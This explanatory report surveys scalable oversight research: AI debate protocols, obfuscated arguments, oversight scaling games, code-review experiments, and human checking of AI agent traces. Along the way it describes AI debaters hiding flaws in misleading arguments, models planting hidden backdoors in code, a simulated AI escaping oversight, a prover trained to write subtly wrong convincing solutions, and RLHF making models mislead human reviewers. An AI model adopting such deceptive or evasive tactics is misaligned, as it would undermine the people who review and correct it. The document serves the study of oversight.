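The judge only has to check the additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. A range of a million numbers would take 20 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice had told the truth from the start, Bob would have had no false claim to show the judge.

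A debate about code could go the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system writes a large pull request and a second claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes one call to a library, the first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the version in production doesn't match that documentation. The judge can look up which version is in production without understanding the rest of the pull request.

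*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge needs to read. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step in a computation made of simple yes-or-no operations, and the other, Bob, points to a step that doesn't follow. If there are about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more (the step's two inputs and its output) to check it.

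A judge who can only make quick checks can settle questions in NP by looking at one answer and its certificate. Irving and colleagues prove that a debate between perfect debaters lets the same judge settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an open empirical question. In the prime-counting example, Bob can refute Alice only if he knows which of her counts is wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) also objects that the two AI systems may differ in ability and that neither may be truthful.

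### Splitting a task into smaller questions

Task decomposition also breaks a large question into smaller ones, but someone answers all of them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time.

To decide whether the shop's address migration is safe to merge, a reviewer could ask three smaller questions: whether the new columns hold every address unchanged, whether all the code that reads addresses now uses the new columns, and whether the shop can still undo the migration. The reviewer could divide the second question again, into one question per file. People or AI systems answer the smallest questions, and the reviewer combines their answers to answer the larger questions and finally the original one. Iterated amplification uses this process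 for training, combining answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard one (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026).

Decomposition takes more work than debate because there is no opponent to choose which part to examine. If every question splits in two and this repeats for 20 levels, there are about a million questions at the lowest level. Decomposition requires answering all of them, whereas a debate follows one path and requires answering only the question at its end.

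A reviewer can also answer every smaller question correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. For example, if the list of questions leaves out the file that prints invoices, the reviewer may never check whether that file reads the old column. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found a related problem in tests with human debaters and judges, where a dishonest debater could make a series of true claims that were misleading together. They addressed it by letting the debaters also argue about whether the claims supported the answer. Splitting a review into smaller questions makes each check easier, but the reviewer must also check that the answers together support the conclusion.

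*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a system that applies decomposition to long mathematical solutions. OSVerify divides a solution into pieces, looks for errors in each, and then uses a separate validator to check every alleged error, because a checker that examines many pieces has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument that contains a fatal error without either debater knowing where it is.

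Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the range of possible smaller factors in two and claims that neither half contains a factor. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. But the test doesn't reveal the factors, so he has to guess which half to dispute, and guess again each time Alice splits it. His chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so the claim that the judge finally checks will almost certainly be true.

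Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard and testing for primality is easy. They were more worried by ordinary physics questions, such as one about a train on a circular track, and they could construct obfuscated arguments for every one they studied. The debater keeps choosing subclaims that sound reasonable and have about a 50% chance of being true if the overall answer is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has plenty of false claims to build on, none of which stands out.

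The judge can't reject a long argument just because one side suspects an unknown flaw in it, since a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Honest arguments can also be fragile. If an argument needs all 30 of its steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion, assuming the doubts are independent.

The same difficulty arises in code review even when the agent is honest. If a change has 1,000 plausible steps and one of them is wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 steps at random has only a 6% chance of finding the mistake.

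Researchers have proposed several replies, each restricting the arguments that a judge can accept. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent can then look for the flaw directly, and the person makes only a fixed number of judgements, however long the argument is. For a legal contract, this might mean reading a few sentences. An honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computing power, even against an opponent whose computing power is unlimited.

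The weakness is that a complete argument has to exist and be short enough to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system might reach an answer in a few steps of its own reasoning, while an argument that people can follow is too long to produce.

The 2025 paper with the pull-request example is about prover-estimator debate, which avoids writing everything out. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice earns a reward only if she can say which estimate is wrong and in which direction. They then repeat the process for a subclaim that Alice chooses, and at the end human judgement replaces Bob's estimate.

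Suppose Alice makes four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can estimate a 75% chance that each is true and a 0% chance that all four are. Alice can't improve on the 75% because she doesn't know where the flaw is, so she gains nothing by making an argument whose flaw even she can't find. The paper proves that Bob can always find estimates like these without much more computing than Alice uses, but the bound on his computing grows steeply with the number of subclaims. One factor in the bound is about 4,000 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

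An honest Alice can win if she can answer all the subclaims herself and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. The paper measures stability with a number ρ. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε.

Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of the eight removes the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a 25% probability of being overturned, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 1,000. Even for stable arguments, the reward that the theorem guarantees for honesty shrinks quickly with depth. With a ρ of 4 and five levels of subclaims, the guaranteed reward is 1/4,096, which could be a very weak signal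 to train on.

If Alice has no stable argument for her claim, the protocol rejects it even if it is true. This rule allows false alarms in order to avoid missed errors. An earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

Chen and colleagues' protocols remove the second debater and let a person check a single AI system by sampling the judgements behind its result. This works if the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same when a small share of those judgements are wrong. Suppose a result rests on 1,000 judgements and could be wrong only if more than 50 of them were. Checking 60 at random would then expose a wrong result about 95% of the time, compared with 6% if a single wrong judgement could make the result wrong. The protocols also need cryptography or further proofs to stop the AI system from changing the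 questions. Redundancy can make a result more robust, for example if several people answer the same question and the majority decides.

### How far a weaker overseer can reach

The theorems assume ideal debaters or ideal judges. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They rated the models with Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about 10 games in 11.

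For each game, the researchers fitted a line relating skill at the game to general ability, as measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system scored 400 points above its overseer in general ability. The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

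| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge would succeed 50% of the time by tossing a coin. Random play almost never wins the other games. Success rates fall further for stronger systems.

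These figures are extrapolations from simple games, not forecasts for real oversight. The models were instructed to deceive, and the faults hidden in the programs were often obvious to people. The slopes of the lines may be more informative than the percentages. In Debate, general ability helped the judge but not the debaters, while in Backdoor Code it helped the model that planted the fault more than the one looking for it.

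*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to coding and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic led the judge to accept a smaller share of wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, while rejecting about the same share of correct ones. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on an AI reviewer, it is easy to test whether it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge does.

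Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in that experiment, so a single independent critique may be enough. Extra rounds may matter more in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that they helped when the judge was weak. The type of judge could matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges.

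Cooperation between AI systems carries a different risk. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) models two AI consultants and a judge who almost always adopts an answer they agree on, so if both consultants made the same error, the judge would usually accept it.

### Which outputs can carry their own evidence

An agent's designer can often choose an output that is easier to check. An ideal check meets the three conditions in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026): it accepts only true claims, takes far less work than producing the answer, and still works when a system is trained to get past it. The paper argues that such checks exist only where formal rules determine whether an output is correct, as in machine-checked proofs, running programs and games. Other outputs can still include useful evidence, but they leave more for a person to judge.

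| Output | Evidence the agent can attach | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theorem | A Lean proof | Whether it is the intended theorem |
| Bug report | An input that makes the program fail | Whether the program should behave differently |
| Migrated addresses | A comparison with the old text for every customer | Whether the old text was right |
| Factual claim in a report | The passage that supports it | Whether the source is reliable and representative |
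| Business strategy | Sources for the figures behind it | Whether the strategy is wise |

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes that people review the decisions and contracts a program has to satisfy instead of the code, and that machines check each change against them. The decisions are short and change less often than the code. The proposal is untested, and it works only if people can write down what they want. For example, the shop's owner might never have thought to specify that postcodes can start with a zero.

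Nobody has an easy and reliable way to check research judgement, strategy or taste. Barnes and Christiano suggest this is because experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't write an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Their confidence comes partly from concepts and instincts they developed through experience. An AI system that learns in a similar way may also be right without being able to show it. Waiting for the outcome is a limited check, because a research programme can take years to fail, and a company that enters a market doesn't find out what would have happened if it had stayed out.

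Some parts of such work are usually easier to check than others. An agent that recommends entering a market can attach a source for every sales figure and the spreadsheet behind its forecast. If the recommendation rests on several independent reasons, any one of which could fail without changing the conclusion, the reviewer can learn something about the whole by checking a sample of them. But if it depends on a single guess about how a competitor will react, the reviewer could confirm every figure and still have little idea whether the recommendation is right.

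## Experiments with people reviewing code written by people

Most code changes come without a proof that they are correct, so someone has to read them. To learn what helps reviewers find errors, researchers plant errors in a change, show it to groups of reviewers in different forms, and count the errors each group finds. These experiments provide evidence about batch size, granularity and legibility. They provide little evidence about ease of verification, because the reviewers worked in a browser that displayed the code but didn't run it, and they don't cover reversibility.

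These experiments can also test the common advice to keep changes small. This advice combines three separate ideas: fewer lines, one purpose per change, and a helpful reading order. A change can follow one of these without following the others. For example, a 40-line change can have two unrelated purposes, and a 1,000-line change that renames one function everywhere has a single purpose.

### One purpose per change

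For *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, di Biase and colleagues recruited 12 professional developers and 16 master's and doctoral students. Each participant first added three features to JPacman, a small arcade game, to learn its code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files. Some of the lines gave one of the game's enemies a new behaviour, and the rest made an unrelated change, moving some logic that all the enemies shared. Half the participants received both changes in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each. The researchers had planted three errors for each participant to find, so the highest possible total for each group of 14 was 42.

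| Measure | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if splitting had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and only the drop in false alarms meets that standard. In one false alarm, a reviewer of the combined change objected that a loop never used one of its variables, although the variable set how many times the loop ran. Screen recordings suggested that reviewers of the split version looked up more of the surrounding code, which may have helped them avoid such mistakes.

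Even this result is fragile. The reported effect size implies that six of the 14 reviewers in one group each raised a false alarm, compared with one of 14 in the other. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a p-value of 0.08.

Splitting the change made no measurable difference to the number of errors found, the time reviewers took to find them, the length of the review, or the answers to questions about the change's purpose. Reviewers rated the split version as better organised. The paper also reports that they suggested more improvements to it, but individual reviewers varied so much that this difference could easily be chance.

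The experiment can't rule out an effect on detection either. Judging by the spread of the results, splitting could have lowered the detection rate by about 26 percentage points or raised it by about 12. According to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim tested a tool that splits changes automatically, using 18 students and 36 reviews. Di Biase and colleagues, who tested whether its results would hold up, report that the students did their review tasks better with split changes and took about as long. The later experiment reproduced only the finding about time.

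### Fewer lines

Both of di Biase's groups had the same 100 lines to read, so that experiment tested the effect of separating changes by purpose but not the effect of the amount of code. *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019) compared changes of different sizes. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed a small change to the text editor jEdit and then two larger ones in random order. Most of the errors were planted.

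| Change | Lines shown | Errors present | Share found | Average time | Seconds per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 3 | 59% | 8.5 min | 16 |
| Large A | 490 | 9 | 35% | 23.9 min | 3 |
| Large B | 233 | 10 | 35% | 26.9 min | 7 |

The three changes contained different errors, so the fairest comparison uses one type found in both the small change and change A, passing two values to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, which let users rearrange columns in a file list, the code swapped a column's old and new positions. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 (76%) noticed this. Change A had two such errors, and reviewers found each only 32% to 40% of the time.

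The larger change clearly made this type of error harder to find, but its length may not have been the reason. Change A was also more complex, and everyone reviewed the small change first. Tiredness probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because it was about as wide for people who reviewed change A second as for those who reviewed it last.

Haste plausibly explains why reviewers did worse on the larger changes. They spent 16 seconds per line on the small change and 3 on change A, although part of the difference is the fixed effort of starting a review. Reviewers who took longer also found more errors, about one more for every extra 15 minutes. If the larger changes had instead overloaded reviewers' working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it), performance should have dropped more for those with less of it. Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this,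 but they leave both explanations open. If haste is the cause, a team could get some of the benefit of small changes by allowing more time for large ones.

The batch model in the theory section needs a figure like this for b, the rate at which work grows with batch size. Suppose there is one error per 100 lines and each missed error adds two hours of work. If the share of errors missed rises linearly from 24% at 31 lines to 64% at 490, missed errors alone make b about 0.001, and the best batch is about 107 lines instead of 200. If a missed error adds only half an hour, the best batch is about 214 lines. These estimates assume that length causes the whole drop in detection, so they probably underestimate the best batch size.

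None of these reviewers saw a large change split into small ones, as the advice recommends. Splitting a change means more reviews, and people tire of reviewing. In the last review, participants spent an average of 21 minutes and found 3.0 errors, down from 30 minutes and 3.7 errors in the one before. Someone who had to approve change A in 16 pieces might review the early ones very carefully and the rest with very little care.

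### Checklists

Baum, Schneider, Bacchelli and two other researchers later gave the same three changes to Java developers at an outsourcing company in India. The 67 developers whose results they analysed found 12.5% of the errors in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B. As in the earlier experiment, developers did worse on the larger changes, but they also reviewed the small change first.

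Participants in the earlier experiment found almost five times as large a share of the errors in the small change as the company's developers did, although the code was identical. Most of the company's developers didn't regularly review code, and many had already worked more than eight hours that day. A detection rate therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the change, so a team can't measure it once and treat it as a score for the change.

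The later experiment tested checklists. Some developers reviewed without help, some had a list of 18 items, and some had a guided version that took them through the items for one piece of code at a time. The plain list was associated with finding errors faster in change B, the most complex of the three changes. The guided version was associated with a higher detection rate in the small change, but this association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences such as stress and hours worked. The guided version also added half an hour to the session on average.

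This is weak support for checklists, especially because the researchers made sure that at least one item related to each error. A real checklist can't have that advantage, because nobody knows beforehand which errors a change contains. However, the developers found so few errors, with or without help, that the experiment can't show much about how useful the help was.

### Reading order

Baum and colleagues also varied the order in which reviewers saw the parts of the two larger changes. According to their theory, a good order keeps related parts together and presents information before the reader needs it. Each participant reviewed one change in a better order and the other in a worse one. Reviewers found a median of 10.1 errors per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The researchers had wanted at least 60 participants,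 but only 50 of the 92 who submitted the first review finished all three.

Reviewers can find some errors only, or much more easily, by combining several parts of the code. One example is the shop's numeric postcode, which reviewers can miss if they each see only one piece of the change. Participants with better working memory, measured by a test of remembering letters while doing arithmetic, tended to find more of these errors (a correlation of 0.24) but no more of the other errors.

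There is better evidence that a file's position in the list matters. Review tools usually sort files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) had 106 people review five short Java files, with one error in the first file and another in the last. The two faulty files swapped places for about half of the participants.

One error gave customers a 10% discount only from membership level 3, although the documentation set it at level 2. When the file with this error came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the error. When the file came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.011). The other error was a missing "break" command, which caused the program to apply a second shipping surcharge to British orders. Reviewers found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, a difference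 that could be due to chance (p = 0.35).

Fregnan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a reviewer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern but has to compare the code with its documentation to find the discount error. However, detection of both errors fell, and the experiment is too small to show that position affects them differently.

People sometimes overstate these results. A talk published by Never Work in Theory describes reviewers as 175% more likely to find the discount error when its file came first. That figure is the increase in the odds, while the probability rose from 36% to 61%, an increase of about 69%.

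Reviewers also had the first file on screen for longer, 8.6 minutes compared with 6.1 for the last. About three quarters of them thought a file's position hadn't affected whether they found the errors. But 64% of the 1,355 developers surveyed in *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) worried that the default order might make them miss bugs. *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (Shape of Code, 2022) reanalyses the data Fregnan and colleagues collected from real GitHub projects, and estimates that each successive file gets about 16% fewer comments.

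Some programmers recommend reading the tests before the main code, because tests show what the code is supposed to do. *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 92 participants, most of them developers, who reviewed changes to JPacman. One group saw the tests first and another saw the main code first, and both had to click a button to see the other part. A third group saw only the main code and found 28% of its errors, no more than the groups that also had the tests.

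| Share found | Tests first | Main code first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the tests | 40% | 17% |
| Errors in the main code | 28% | 33% |
| Maintainability problems in the tests | 18% | 13% |
| Maintainability problems in the main code | 8% | 21% |

With the tests first, reviewers found more errors in the tests and fewer maintainability problems in the main code. Only these two differences are statistically significant. Maintainability problems are faults, such as misleading names, that don't break the program but make it harder to change later. Review time didn't differ significantly. Reading the tests first therefore seems to have moved reviewers' attention from the main code to the tests. It didn't help them understand the main code well enough to find more of its errors. The button may have exaggerated this shift, since Spadini and colleagues couldn't be sure that everyone used it. However,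 their results were similar when they counted only the code each reviewer saw first.

This tradeoff can still be worthwhile. A faulty test can let faulty code through for years. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) cites research in which 47% of the projects examined had test bugs that were later reported and fixed. If the shop plans to rely on an agent's tests instead of reading all of its code, the reviewer should probably start with the tests.

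### How well the advice holds up

When the shop's agent splits 1,500 lines into six pull requests, it reduces the lines per decision, separates changes by purpose and sets a reading order. If reviewers then find more errors, the shop can't tell which of these helped. The experiments support the three to different degrees.

Detection rates were higher for changes with fewer lines, but only in a comparison of different changes. Splitting a change by purpose may reduce false alarms, leaving the author fewer mistaken objections to answer, but these experiments don't show that it helps reviewers find more errors. The order in which reviewers read a change affects which errors they find. An author can influence that order without splitting the change. For example, it takes almost no effort to add a sentence to the description telling the reviewer to start with the column definitions.

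A direct test of whether splitting a large change helps reviewers catch more errors would give some reviewers a 500-line change whole and others the same lines in five pieces, with the same total time. The change would have to include errors that span two pieces, because splitting might hide them. Until someone runs such a test, splitting large changes for this purpose is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect.

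### Applying the results to agents

All of Tao and Kim's participants were students, as were more than half of di Biase's. The later experiments on size, position and tests used mainly developers, but they were volunteers reading unfamiliar code in a single session. Reviews in the test-first experiment took about six minutes on average. Di Biase and colleagues point out that combined changes might do more harm to someone who has to judge many changes every day. A person who supervises several agents is in that position.

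The code also contained far more errors than usual. The small jEdit change had three errors in 31 lines, and one participant said they rarely saw code that bad. Reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. None of these experiments measured how carefully people review after approving a long run of faultless changes, say 30 from an agent, when they may not look as hard at the next one.

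For these experiments, researchers also chose errors that human programmers typically make, such as swapped values, missing commands and faulty copying and pasting. Automatic checkers can now catch some of these before a person sees the code. In the failed agent patches that Guo and colleagues studied, the agent had usually left out something the task required. If an agent leaves out the file that prints invoices, that file won't appear in the list the reviewer sees, even if the change is split into smaller ones.

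Showing reviewers what else a change affects might help them notice omissions. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues in which 11 practitioners and students using such a tool found more bugs while reviewing quickly. The sample is very small, but the idea fits agents' errors better than a rule about length does.

An agent can split a change that mixes two purposes in minutes, while a human author may need an hour, so asking an agent for the split can be worthwhile even if the benefit is uncertain. But the reviewer still has to start each additional review.

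The finding about position is the most likely to hold outside software, because psychologists have found that people generally pay less attention to later items in a sequence. An agent that submits 40 invoices for approval could put the doubtful ones first, if it can tell which they are.

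## Experiments with people checking the work of AI

In the code-review experiments, people checked code that other people had written. In more recent experiments, people check the work of an AI system and usually read the system's own account of that work. Researchers have varied how the system presents its work, how they train it, and what help the reviewer gets. The results provide evidence about legibility, the granularity of the trace and ease of verification, but not about batch size or reversibility. Only one of the main experiments included code. The others used web research, school mathematics, questions about a text and little-known facts, so their results should apply more readily to office work. However, the tasks were short and nearly all had one right answer, which office work often lacks.

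### Checking what an agent did on the web

Magentic-UI is a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser for a user. It records a trace that lists each action with a reason, summarises each group of actions and stores screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors with such a trace. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

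In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks to do at the same time. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items in the cart when the browser showed two, and the participant believed the trace. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some investigated only if the final answer looked odd.

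For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries, with the full trace still available:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The citation summary justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions, such as that a museum member would bring no guests.

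Participants judged three finished tasks with each summary. In two of the three, the agent's answer was wrong.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

This is weak evidence for the specification. Each summary had its own set of tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants also spent the most time and opened the full trace most often when using the specification, and this extra checking may have helped more than the format did.

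Half of the participants said they had accepted a wrong answer at least once because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they might have followed a similar process themselves. But a reasonable process can fail at a single step. In the first study, the agent often opened the right recipe page but didn't scroll down to the appetisers, and a box labelled "open the recipe page" looks the same whether or not the agent scrolled. A flowchart of the online shop's address migration would also look reasonable even if the postcode column were numeric.

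The third study tested an interface that placed the requirements and assumptions beside the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or assumption highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

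| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to find a real error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when they missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. With only 12 participants, the intervals are wide. The new interface might have reduced accuracy or improved it a lot, it might not have saved any time, and its effect on confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

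The small gain in accuracy came entirely from a drop in false alarms, from two to none. The reported averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a detection rate of 54%.

The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the original display, participants who accepted an answer had an average confidence of 5.05 if it was right and 3.64 if it was wrong, so low confidence was a useful sign of an error. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so low confidence no longer indicated an error. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A tick would be more reliable if it came from a separate check, such as a program that compares the shop's old and new addresses.

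Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have hidden a benefit by reducing the difference between the displays. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, so a working system might do better or worse.

Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it had ignored and what it had looked for but not found. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. Code reviewers have the same difficulty with omissions. A list of assumptions helps a little, because each assumption points to an alternative the agent didn't pursue.

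### A diagram that did help

The flowchart's poor result doesn't mean that diagrams are bad for checking. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten contained an error in one step. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats.

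| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Text with coloured numbers, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Lines of simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph linking the quantities | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy, but the differences between the three were not significant. The differences in time could also be due to chance. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, presumably by a copying mistake. However, it also reports separate comparisons between the formats.

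Because 90% of the solutions were wrong, a student who called every solution wrong would have scored higher than any of the four groups. With so few correct solutions, the experiment shows very little about false alarms. The stronger result is that students with the graph were better at naming the faulty step, which is hard to do by guessing.

The graph probably helped because it gave students everything they needed to find the error. It showed every number, with the original problem beside it. The flowchart of the agent's work reduced many actions to a few boxes and often left out the detail that was wrong. A diagram of an agent's work is therefore likely to help only if it keeps the details where errors occur. The interactive formats also had coloured variables and a summary of the problem, which may have helped as much as the graph.

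### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Besides improving the interface, which mostly rearranges what a model has written, developers can train the model to write in a way that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, first showed why this might be necessary by training a model on school mathematics and rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways and were eventually almost unintelligible. People took longer to judge them and made more mistakes.

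The researchers then tried a method called the prover-verifier game:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. The researchers know the right answers, so they can label the examples.
2. A much larger model, the prover, gets a problem and one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the misleading role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
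3. The researchers replace some of the verifier's training examples with the prover's new solutions.
4. Both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins with the new mixture of examples.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and the errors became subtler. Early misleading solutions contained obvious nonsense. A later one calculated how many gallons of paint would cover 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error was giving 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which made the rounded-up answer four gallons instead of three.

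The researchers recruited 75 people to test whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. Participants had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and made almost 16,000 judgements. They were faster and more accurate with helpful solutions from later rounds of training. By the end of training, the model solved many more problems, and participants could judge its solutions about as well as those it wrote before this training. The training therefore kept the solutions legible as the model improved, but didn't make them more legible than they were at the start.

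Training the model to be checkable made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. A team that used the checkable model would have twice as many wrong answers to catch. If reviewers caught half of the accurate model's errors, they would have to catch three quarters of the checkable model's errors to let through the same number.

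The result also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover may more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

Their finding that people got worse at judging the misleading solutions has less evidence behind it, because it comes from a pilot study of ten people. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

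The loss of accuracy may be avoidable. Kim and Lee trained one model to solve problems and another, the "translator", to rewrite the solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A single model trained to do both jobs got only 22.3%, but it had to write a checkable solution without working the problem out first, which Kim and Lee acknowledge may have been another main reason for its low accuracy. They saw that the translated solutions were generally shorter and better structured, but they didn't test them with people.

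Translation suits arguments that a reader can check without knowing where they came from, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. It is less suitable for a report of what an agent did. For example, a clear rewrite of the shop's log couldn't show that the agent had copied every address. This kind of training also needs problems with known answers, and most agents' work has no known answer.

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

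Developers also commonly train models on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. A wrong answer that looks right can get as high a rating as a correct one.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how RLHF affects reviewers. They trained small models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own tests. The table shows overreliance, measured as the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

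| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted ratings from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

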